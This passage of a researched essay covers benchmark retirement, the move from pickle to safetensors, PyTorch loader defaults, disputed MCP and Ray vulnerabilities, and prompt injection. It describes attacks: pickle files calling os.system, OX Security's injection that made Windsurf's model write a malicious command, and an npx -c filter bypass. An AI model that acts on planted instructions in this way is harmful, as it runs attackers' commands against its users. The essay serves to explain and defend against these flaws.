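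OpenAI could also afford to audit, and it had reasons to care about the result. It includes coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide how dangerous a model is, so a misleading score could distort its own safety decisions. By contrast, a translation researcher who reports a misleading gain in BLEU gets a publication, and the error mostly harms readers who build on the result. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it tested, which is a reason to want independent checks. The outside audits of SWE-bench Pro also found that many of its tasks were faulty.

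The availability of a substitute only partly explains whether researchers abandon a flawed measure. SWE-bench Pro made it easier for OpenAI to drop the old benchmark in February, but OpenAI recommended the new benchmark before auditing its tests as thoroughly as it had the old one's. In July, OpenAI retracted that recommendation even though it had no new coding benchmark to suggest, and called on others to build one with experienced developers. Translation researchers had 108 candidates to replace BLEU but did not agree on which to choose. COMET became more widely used partly because researchers could compare metrics in the same contests.

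Replacing BLEU also requires more people to act than changing which coding scores are reported. A few companies decide which coding scores to publish when they release a model, while hundreds of authors and reviewers influence whether papers use BLEU each year. Those authors cannot calculate a new metric for an old system unless someone has kept the system's translations or can rebuild the system.

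### Who still reports the coding scores

Both benchmarks remained in public view after OpenAI's decisions. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but kept its page for the benchmark, which covers the 484 tasks that run properly on its computers. Epoch had upgraded its testing software in February, the month OpenAI stopped reporting the score. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published SWE-bench Pro results on a public dashboard before the retraction, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

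Epoch AI's choice is reasonable for a historical record, since the older scores give some idea of how models improved when the tasks were hard for them. People who visit the page see the warning label, but a company that quotes the figure in an advertisement can leave it out.

### Repeated advice on testing defences

Researchers have also had to repeat advice about how to test defences against manipulated inputs meant to fool a model. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine published defences with attacks designed for each one and defeated seven, six of them completely. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues retested thirteen more in the same way and defeated them all. In 2025 a larger team that again included Carlini retested twelve defences for language models and broke through most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original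 papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

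## How was an unsafe file format partly replaced?

Changing a file format should be easier than dropping a flawed metric, because a program can copy the same numbers from an old file into a new one, while a researcher who drops a metric can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. For years, most people who shared trained models saved them with pickle, a part of the Python programming language. Pickle files can run commands on the computer that opens them. Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. Many of the best-known models now use it, but in March 2025 about 45% of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files.

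### How a pickle file runs a program

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a set of Python objects. Pickle saves them as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and a small interpreter inside Python carries out those instructions when somebody loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The interpreter keeps a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from. Some instructions add simple values, such as a number or "false". One instruction finds a Python function by name and adds it to the stack, and another calls that function and adds the result. When the instructions end, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

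These function calls let a programmer who designs a new kind of object specify which function should rebuild it. Pickle writes the function's name and inputs into the file. For example, the function for an object that holds weights might read them from a second file. But the interpreter will call any function named in the file. An attacker can name `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system, and supply a command that deletes the user's files. If this call comes before the instructions that rebuild the model, the model may still load as usual. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine.

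Warnings about pickle are older than its use for sharing models. The release notes for Python 2.3, in 2003, included a warning not to load pickled data from untrusted sources. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), Marco Slaviero published the first account of how to write pickle attacks in 2011. PyTorch, released several years later, still used pickle to save models. This was convenient, and not very dangerous for researchers who loaded only their own files. The danger grew when millions of people began to download models from strangers.

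### A format with nothing to run

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header, which lists the name and number type of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. A program loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers, and no part of the format can call a function. But the file cannot describe the model's architecture, meaning the calculations that use the weights, so the loading program must get that from somewhere else.

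Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI then commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library. The firm's May 2023 report identified no flaw that would let a file run code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the auditors found imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks. Without those checks, a single file could be valid in two formats at once. The maintainers fixed both problems and published the full report.

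The three organisations waited for the audit before pushing users to adopt the format. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, already used a model's safetensors file over other formats if the user had installed the safetensors library. After the audit, Hugging Face planned to install that library automatically and, after a few more months of feedback, to make Transformers save models as safetensors by default. It wanted enough users to have the safetensors library first so that people with older versions of Transformers could still open newly saved models.

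### Who converted the old models?

Hugging Face also built a tool that lets anyone convert any existing public model, even one they don't own. The user gives the tool the model's address, and it converts the file and sends the result to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore.

Casey and colleagues read the histories of the 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated safetensors, contained at least one model file and had changed in 2024. Somebody had added a safetensors file to 418 of them, and in 95.7% of those cases the owner had simply accepted a pull request from the conversion tool. Of the repositories that adopted the new format, 98.7% also kept the old file. Owners had a reason to keep it, since older programs may need it, but anyone who runs such a program still loads a pickle file.

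The sample leaves out newer models and old ones that nobody touched in 2024, so it represents maintained older models better than Hugging Face as a whole. The tool's full record is less impressive. Of the 43,596 pull requests that Casey and colleagues collected, owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate was 93% when Hugging Face's own staff had made the request. Casey and colleagues suggest that other developers may not trust the tool. Some may not, but strangers could also have requested conversions of models whose owners had lost interest, and an unanswered request could reflect either distrust or lack of interest. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

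Some owners had good reasons for caution. In the 27 pull requests with a real discussion, the main concern was whether the converted model still worked. A few people reported a corrupted file or worse results. The conversion tool also had a security hole, because it opened the old files with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which ran any instructions they contained. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use this to hijack the conversion service.

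### How much did speed help?

Safetensors files load faster as well as more safely. EleutherAI put the gain at "around 100x faster on CPU", meaning on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. The organisation was promoting the format, and the announcement does not describe the test. A program can also read just one part of a safetensors file, which helps when a large model has to be split across several chips.

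Developers notice faster loading every day, but they benefit from a safer format only if an attack would otherwise have happened. The person who converts a model also gains little from its safety, since the danger falls mainly on the strangers who download it. This is an externality of the kind Ross Anderson described, and speed partly makes up for it because owners load their own models too. In one of the discussions that Casey and colleagues read, a developer explained that the precaution mattered less than the fact that "Safetensors are loaded much faster into WebUI", a program for generating images.

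One remark is weak evidence, but two other cases suggest that speed matters. GGUF, a format released in August 2023, was designed for loading and running language models quickly, and it became the default in some popular software without being promoted mainly for security. PyTorch introduced a safer way of loading pickle files in November 2022, but it was no faster, and it remained optional until PyTorch changed the default more than two years later. Neither case isolates the effect of speed, because GGUF also suited particular programs and the safer loader rejected some files that people needed.

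The history of the older models suggests that automation mattered more than speed. If speed had been enough to persuade their owners, more of them would have converted the files themselves, but nearly all waited for a pull request they could accept with one click. Most of the safetensors files that owners added without the tool date from after November 2023, some months after Hugging Face announced its plan to change how Transformers saves models. That timing is consistent with the new default having an effect, though Casey and colleagues did not test for one. Speed probably made owners and library maintainers more willing to accept the change, but the tool and the defaults seem to have caused most of it.

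### What is still in pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of each format at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. There were 2,296 such repositories at the start and 16,661 at the end. At the end, 44.9% still contained a pickle file, including some from Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle.

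Repositories with a pickle file had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising, which Kellas and colleagues take as a sign that pickle remains a threat. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and an up-to-date copy of Transformers will normally load the safetensors file. The 400 million monthly downloads of models available only as pickle are a better measure of exposure, although they too include repeated downloads by automatic systems.

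Some new models still come with pickle files. The makers of the Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 language models released them as safetensors. Other people then trained these models further, and some of the resulting derivatives include an extra pickle file that records the training settings. The weights of these derivatives are safe to load, but opening the settings file carries the same risk as opening any other pickle file.

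In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry-backed body that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes one of its executives calling the format a "de facto standard" for publishing models. This description is fair for the leading new models but less accurate for everything people still download. The format's maintainers called the move a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default, which suggests they did not consider the job finished.

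### PyTorch changes its default

PyTorch's safer way of loading pickle files is a restricted loader, which still follows the file's instructions but can call only a short list of permitted functions. These are enough to rebuild ordinary weights. For more than two years, developers had to turn the loader on by setting an option called `weights_only` to true. Starting with version 2.4, PyTorch warned that the default would change. PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January that the restricted loader was the default in version 2.6.

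*BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, gave a recent attack as an example of the danger. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance had disrupted the training of large models by putting malicious code into checkpoints, the files that store a model partway through training. According to the post, files that contain only weights would still load as before after the change, but programs that loaded a whole model object would fail. To load files with less common kinds of data, developers would have to approve extra functions one by one.

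To estimate how many models the change would affect, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and could examine 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one file called a function that the restricted loader does not permit. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The other 85% could switch to the restricted loader without changing their files, so the old default had been an unnecessary risk for most of these models.

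The new default protects programs whose developers left the option blank, once they update PyTorch. It does not help in the 15% of cases where the loader refuses a file, because the developer then has to approve the missing functions or go back to the unsafe loader. A developer who trusts the file and has a deadline will probably go back, which only requires setting `weights_only=False`. The forum post recommended this setting for programs that load whole model objects.

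Sometimes the maintainer of another library makes this choice for everyone who uses it. Flair, a library for analysing text, switches off the restricted loader because its models need functions that are not on the list. This keeps its old models working but leaves its users with the risk. They call Flair's own loading function, so they may never see PyTorch's option or learn that Flair has changed it. One of Flair's models, which finds names in English text, has had over a million downloads.

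### Flaws in the safer loader

The restricted loader also had a flaw. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only` set to true. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw critical and gives its publication date as 18 April 2025. It affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and version 2.6 had already fixed it. According to the report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had treated the option as safe. The flaw therefore exposed people who had followed that advice but not yet updated.

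A second flaw became public in January 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a specially made file that could corrupt the computer's memory and might let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed two PyTorch versions packaged for the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One was version 1.13.1, which dates from before the new default, so its users get the unsafe loader unless they ask for the restricted one, which has this flaw.

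Even with these flaws, the new default is harder to attack than the old loader, because these attacks required someone to find a bug first, while the old loader only required an attacker to name a function. But the flaws show an advantage of changing the format instead of restricting how the old one is loaded. The restricted loader must still interpret instructions that a stranger wrote, and a mistake in doing so can be serious, whereas a safetensors loader only has to check a header.

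### Scanners on the hosting site

Hugging Face still allows pickle files, but it scans them and shows a warning on the model's page if a file looks suspicious. Most scanners work from a list of forbidden functions, which an attacker can avoid by using an unlisted function or calling a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners in these ways. Security researchers at ReversingLabs also found at least two models on the site that linked to malicious programs and had escaped detection, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

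Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two loaders that allow only listed functions, including their own loader, PickleBall. PickleBall examines the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions a genuine model from that library would need, and blocks the rest. The test set contained 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones.

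| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions in the file | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden actions | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits one short list of functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Permits a separate list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

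Both loaders stopped every attack, but they also blocked many harmless models. PyTorch's loader blocked 95, which were all the harmless models tested from four libraries, including Flair and the YOLO image-recognition software. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 Flair models but only 15 of the 51 from the newer version of YOLO. The test came too early for Zhou's flaw to affect the result much, since none of the 84 malicious models got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

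Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) argue in *SafePickle* that PickleBall is hard to use widely because it needs a separate policy for each library and a complicated set-up. Kellas and colleagues' own account partly supports this, since they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work. Ohayon and colleagues propose a scanner that learns from examples to recognise malicious files, without separate policies. Such a scanner is easier to install on a hosting site but, like the older scanners, it can misjudge a kind of attack that was not among its examples.

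False alarms also make warnings less useful. Hugging Face's scanner marks Flair's name-finding model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and check them against Flair's source code to establish that it was harmless. Few users could do this, and fewer would do it for every model they download.

### Flagged models in working code

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The names of 3,757 of these models (22.1%) appeared in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. The most frequently mentioned was a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automatic tests, so a mention does not always mean that somebody relies on the model.

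The most widely used model that was not made for testing is a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has been downloaded more than 655,000 times, although scanners flag its pickle file as able to run code. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 projects and in 82 public web applications on Hugging Face. Other developers had trained 24 more models from it, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Five projects had published ready-to-run software packages that included it.

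Nguyen and colleagues call this a plausible route for an attack and do not claim that anyone has used it. A flagged file may be harmless. ModelScan, which comes from the same company as the flags, raised false alarms for 16 of the 252 harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' test. But a developer who loads a flagged file without investigating the warning takes a risk.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects to see how developers load such models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a step that checked where a model came from or whether its file had been altered. Their method looks for patterns that occur often, so it could miss a check that only a few developers had written, but such checks cannot be common.

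They then looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that would expose it to the flagged problem, and found 533 that involved unsafe files such as pickle. In 272, the developer had used a convenient loading function that Nguyen and colleagues classify as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Separately, 48 programs explicitly allowed the model's publisher to run code on the user's machine.

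The figure of 261 combines two groups that the new default affects differently. A program that loads a file with PyTorch without setting `weights_only` is unsafe with version 2.5 but uses the restricted loader with version 2.6. A program that sets the option to false is unsafe with both versions. One project in the study downloads a flagged model and loads it this way. The study does not separate the two groups, so it cannot show how much of the danger updating PyTorch would remove.

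### Do developers know about the danger?

Many developers seem to know that pickle is unsafe, but the evidence comes from people who were already discussing the subject, which leaves out those who have never heard of the problem. Casey and colleagues read 418 posts and pull requests about safetensors and found developers who compared it with pickle and worried about the risk. In 2023 EleutherAI described the danger as well known among security specialists but not in the wider machine-learning community. Some more recent discussions also show confusion about what loading a model can do.

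Developers may seldom check for warnings even when they know about the risk, because the warning appears on the model's Hugging Face page, while they work in a file that may contain only the model's name. A colleague who later copies that line of code never visits the page. For ordinary software packages, GitHub and similar services compare a project's list of packages with the CVE catalogue and alert the developer when one has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They recommend a public record of flawed models that such tools could read, so that developers see the warning where they use the model.

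### Code that comes with the model

A developer who uses a model stored in safetensors can still end up running a stranger's code. The file contains only weights, so a model with a new architecture needs separate code to run it, which its publisher often puts in the same repository. In Transformers, a developer allows that code to run by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has its weights in safetensors but comes with its own Python files, which run with full access to the machine if a developer sets the option.

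Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, studied this practice on five model-hosting sites, including Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. They used automatic tools to check the code in about 45,000 repositories for weaknesses and signs of malice, and read more than 600 developer discussions. They concluded that unsafe defaults were widespread, that the sites enforced security unevenly, and that developers remained confused about what they were allowing. They recommend making the sites safer without making models much harder to share, since banning such code would force each user to rebuild every new architecture by hand.

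PyTorch has since also changed a default in its Hub, a service for loading models directly from code repositories. The Hub used to print a warning and then run code from sources that the user had not approved. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now asks the user for confirmation first. This gives a person at a keyboard a chance to reconsider, but nobody is there to answer when a program runs unattended on a server. The program's developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to trust the source, and can skip the prompt by setting `trust_repo` to true.

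## Who must act when the maintainers say the flaw is intended?

When maintainers call a reported flaw intended behaviour, the developers who build on the component have to prevent attacks themselves, and many do so late or not at all. Hugging Face and PyTorch had accepted that opening a model file should not run a stranger's commands. In 2026 the security company OX Security gave a similar warning about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP is partly designed to run commands, so it was less clear who was at fault.

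### How MCP starts a tool

MCP is a shared way of connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a calendar, a database or a flight search. Anthropic released it in November 2024. A tool's developer wraps the tool in a program called an MCP server, and any application that follows the protocol can look up what the server offers and send it requests. TechInformed reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted it. At the end of 2025 Anthropic announced it was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation.

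An MCP server can run on a remote computer, which the application reaches over the internet, or on the same machine as the application. In the local mode, called stdio, the application starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through the channels programs normally use for typed input and printed output. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP's designers originally had local use in mind, with a single application such as Claude Desktop connecting to the server.

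Most developers use one of the official software kits, which are libraries that the MCP project publishes for several programming languages. The developer gives the kit a program name and arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`, and the kit passes them to the operating system without checking them. If the command is `rm` with arguments that delete every file, the kit runs it. The kit then returns an error because `rm` does not respond as an MCP server should, but the files are already gone.

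Running the command is harmless if the developer wrote it. But many applications let users add tools by filling in a form, and some of these run on a machine that many customers share. Anyone who can submit the form can then run any program on that machine.

### What OX Security found

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April 2026, calls the problem critical and systemic. It says the researchers ran commands on six live platforms and sent more than 30 private reports to affected projects.

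The form on Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote connections. OX Security intercepted its own request to test a connection, changed the type to local, and ran a command on Letta's production servers. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave any visitor the token needed to add a tool, and OX found more than 915 copies of it open to the internet. The attack on the code editor Windsurf used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The user copied an innocent-looking prompt from a website. Windsurf's model read different text from the same site and added a malicious command to the editor's settings, and the command ran without further action by the user. OX also counted Cursor, Gemini-CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code as vulnerable, but attacks on those needed some action by the user.

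OX estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads are a measure of how widely developers use the kits, but an application is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the start command. OX also had a commercial interest, since the same announcement advertised new features in its products that detect the problem. Its findings about particular projects are more reliable than its totals because the projects' developers could check them, and some confirmed them by issuing fixes.

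### Anthropic's position and OX's

OX argued that AI developers cannot be expected to know about the danger, because they inherit it from the official kit, which gives no warning. A change to the kits would reach every project that uses them. OX proposed that developers write the permitted commands in advance and let users choose from them. Alternatively, the kit could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set `allow_unsafe_command_execution` to true. OX also mentioned a kit-wide list of approved programs.

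Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, the main source for Anthropic's reply, the company called the behaviour expected and the local mode a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking inputs. Anthropic did not object to publication.

The Model Context Protocol project says in its security policy that a malicious local server can already run any code because somebody started it. The kit does not try to protect the application and the server from each other and "is not a sandbox", a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach. The project's *Security Best Practices* describes local mode as "not inherently vulnerable" and makes applications responsible for the precautions. An application that offers one-click installation of local tools must show the user the entire command, identify it as dangerous and wait for approval. Running the tool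 in a sandbox is only recommended.

Anthropic's best argument is that the kit receives the same text whether the developer typed `python myapp.py` or a stranger entered it in a form. The application can distinguish the two, and it can require a login, restrict the form to administrators or accept only remote tools. Developers' software also commonly starts other programs. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO compared local mode to `npm install`, which programmers routinely use to download and run other people's code.

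This argument is a reason why the kit cannot check commands reliably, but not a reason to omit a warning. OX's second proposal doesn't require identifying where the command came from, only that the developer acknowledge that the application will run whatever it receives.

When the MCP maintainers accept a report about one kit as a vulnerability, their policy is to check whether the other kits share the fault and to release the repairs together. OX wanted this kind of coordinated repair, but the maintainers do not start the process for behaviour they consider intentional.

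### Outside opinions

Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research had exposed "a shocking gap" in basic AI infrastructure (*Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*). Patch Day Alert reports that an initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also regarded the flaw as systemic.

Many of the other published opinions come from companies that sell security products, though not all of these companies agree with OX. Penligent argues that starting a program is fine in itself but becomes dangerous when users, models or marketplaces can change which program runs. Archestra accepts local mode when there is one trusted caller, but wants maintainers to stop dismissing reports about it as something they won't fix.

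The most useful independent assessment is the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026. The agency does not mention OX or rule on its proposals. It describes the protocol as flexible and underspecified, and concludes that its security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", which is close to OX's diagnosis. But its recommendations are mostly for organisations that adopt MCP, which should check every parameter, restrict what each tool can reach, and scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers. The agency also wants a clearer specification.

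One of the agency's examples supports both sides. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, accepted unverified input that let an attacker run code, until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Anthropic treated the problem as a vulnerability when the fault lay in its own application, which is consistent with its view that applications must check their inputs. But if developers at the company that designed the protocol could make this kind of mistake, a small team using the kit for the first time is likely to make it too.

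### Repairs in individual projects

OX Security's announcement lists ten affected products, three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one as having issued a warning, and six only as reported. Some of the six may have been fixed since publication. Maintainers did not always answer private reports quickly. OX Security told LangFlow's maintainers about the flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried several ways of reaching them before they acknowledged it on 18 March.

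LiteLLM, which passes applications' requests to many different AI models, made one of the better-documented repairs. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that LiteLLM now starts a local server only if the command names one of seven programs, including `python`, `npx` and `docker`. It checks again when it starts the server, so older saved commands cannot bypass the rule. Customers can add programs to the list. Only administrators can now test a tool before saving it, whereas previously anyone with a valid access key could. The company stressed that people without a key had never been able to reach the flaw.

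Attackers did use the testing feature. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those known to have been exploited, according to The Hacker News (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* confirms that a user with a low-privilege key could run any command on the host, and that version 1.83.7, available since April, fixed this. CISA's listing does not show whether the attacks came before the fix or hit users who had not updated, but anyone still running an older version in June was exposed to a flaw that attackers knew how to use.

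Fixing each project separately also depends on every team getting the details right. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had recognised the danger before OX's report, so it permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. But it permitted `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages and has a `-c` option that runs any command that follows. OX got past the defence in one step by using `npx -c` to run a forbidden command.

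Anthropic did change its guidance. By 20 April, according to MCPProxy (2026), it was advising developers to use local-mode adapters "with caution", which OX's researchers considered ineffective. The protocol's largest revision since its launch followed in July. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, it makes remote servers easier to run on ordinary web infrastructure, brings authorisation closer to existing standards and adds a formal policy for phasing out old features. None of these main changes restricts the start command. The project has updated its security guidance to match the revision, but still describes local mode as not inherently vulnerable.

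### Ray and the disputed entry

Ray is a framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a group of computers called a cluster. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, took much the same position as Anthropic, but three years earlier. Ray accepts programs through an interface called the Jobs API and runs them on the cluster, and in 2023 it did not check who had sent them. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found this in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September.

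The flaw received a CVE that November, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale repaired four other flaws reported at about the same time but refused to treat this one as a bug. According to Plushcap, which summarises company blogs, Anyscale reasoned that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so whoever runs the cluster must keep strangers off the network. Anyscale still planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence. The CVE catalogue records the disagreement by keeping the entry and labelling it "disputed". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), from the US government's vulnerability database, gives the company's objection next to the description of the flaw.

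In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were breaking into Ray clusters, which gave them access to sensitive data and let them hijack the victims' computing power. TechTarget describes this campaign, which Oligo named ShadowRay. In a later campaign, attackers turned hijacked clusters into a self-spreading botnet. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* gives the number of exposed Ray servers as over 230,000. Not all of these were necessarily hijacked, but Anyscale's defence relied on users keeping Ray inside a controlled network, and a very large number of users had not done so.

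In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca suggested that if Ray was not going to check who was connecting, it could at least block connections from outside the local network by default. Users who needed wider access could have enabled it deliberately.

By November 2025, more than two years after Bishop Fox's discovery, Ray offered authentication by token, a secret that the sender must present with each request, but version 2.52.0 left it off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered another CVE for that default on 26 November, and it was rejected within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the report did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the existing entry. A company's account of how people should use its product can help determine whether a dangerous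 default counts as a flaw.

Because of that decision, a technician who runs a newer version with authentication off could search the database and reasonably conclude that there is no problem. Searches leave out rejected entries by default, and the surviving entry lists only Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected.

VulnCheck had noted in its entry that Anyscale planned to enable tokens by default in a future release. In October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) was still labeled disputed and described tokens as optional for customers.

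Anyscale had a weaker case than Anthropic for calling its flaw intended. Ray can check who is sending a program by requiring a token, and legitimate users who have one can still do everything they did before. Some existing scripts would stop working until their owners added the token, but that is less trouble than rebuilding a hijacked cluster. The MCP kit has no equivalent check because it deals only with the application.

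### What could the MCP kits change?

The proposals for the kits differ in how much they would prevent and how many legitimate uses they would break.

| Change to the kits | What it would stop | What it would miss or break |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved programs | Direct use of commands such as `rm` | Approved programs that can run other commands; tools that are not on the list |
| Let users choose only from complete commands written by the developer | Commands supplied by outsiders | Applications whose purpose is to let people add their own tools |
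| Require an explicit option for arbitrary commands | Accidental exposure by developers who had not considered the risk | Developers who set the option and still check nothing |

A list of approved programs is the weakest of these. OX's attack on Flowise is evidence against it, since `npx` and `python` are among the most common ways to start an MCP server and either can run almost anything. LiteLLM's list has the same limitation because, as Dholakia and Jaffer describe it, LiteLLM checks the program's name but not its arguments. LiteLLM's restriction of the testing feature to administrators probably helps more. A list in the official kits would also stop a programmer from starting a tool compiled under its own name until somebody added that name to the list.

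Allowing only complete commands written in advance would work much better for a shared web service, where customers seldom need to run their own programs on the company's machine, than for a code editor, where people use local mode mainly to add their own tools. If the kits imposed this rule everywhere, makers of such editors would have to bypass it or stop using the kits.

Applications like these would need one line of code to set the explicit option. OX's claim that a change to the kits would protect everyone instantly is too strong, because each project would still have to adopt the new kit and its users would have to install the result. Some libraries built on the official kits would also set the option for all their users, as Flair does with PyTorch's unsafe loader. But having to type "unsafe" would warn developers while they write the code, whereas they now learn of the danger from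 reports like OX's or from attacks. Security reviewers could also search the code for the word later.

Anthropic and the other maintainers have little financial reason to make this change, since the losses from a hijacked LangFlow server fall on its operator and users, and they have a reason to avoid breaking working applications. The phase-out policy in the July revision would allow a more gradual change than OX's immediate repair. The kits would first print a warning when the option is missing, and only a later version would refuse to start the program.

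## What changes when experts agree on a flaw but have no complete fix?

When experts agree on a flaw that nobody can remove, developers limit the damage it can do, and users often switch those limits off. The clearest case is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. OX Security used it against Windsurf. Anthropic denied that MCP was flawed, but the companies that make AI agents (language models that can take actions, such as clicking links or running commands) acknowledge prompt injection. They have released agents while saying that they may never fully solve it.

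### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

A language model predicts what comes next in a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model must process. Suppose the invented hospital replaces its message sorter with a language model, and the developer instructs it to rate each message's urgency. A patient ends a message by telling the software to give it the highest rating. The model may do so, because nothing in the sequence reliably separates the patient's sentence from the developer's. Security specialists call such an attack indirect, because the attacker cannot instruct the system directly but can write something it will later process.

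The harm from a planted sentence depends on what the model can do. If the model only gives ratings, the sentence can put one patient ahead of the others. If the model can also open records and send e-mail, an attacker can use the sentence to request those actions too.

Databases have a similar flaw, SQL injection, named after the language of database commands. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, the visitor can type something that ends the intended command and starts another. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only treat the text as a value.

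In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (12 September 2022), the programmer Simon Willison named the flaw and hoped for a remedy with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs and that attacks through the data input still worked. In April 2023 Willison added that the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to carry out on the language models of the time.

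David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two flaws differ because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. He expects these measures to make attacks harder without creating a real boundary between instructions and data. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, much as attackers got past Hugging Face's pickle scanners by calling unlisted functions.

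### Warnings and releases

Four days after naming the flaw, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. He wanted to be confident that he could secure software exposed to this flaw before he shipped it.

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first academic study of indirect attacks, *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat could act on instructions in a web page that were invisible to the reader. They warned of data theft, fraud, false summaries, and messages that spread from one e-mail assistant to the next. They also listed products that companies had connected to language models in the few months since ChatGPT's release, and judged that safeguards and safety tests had not kept up.

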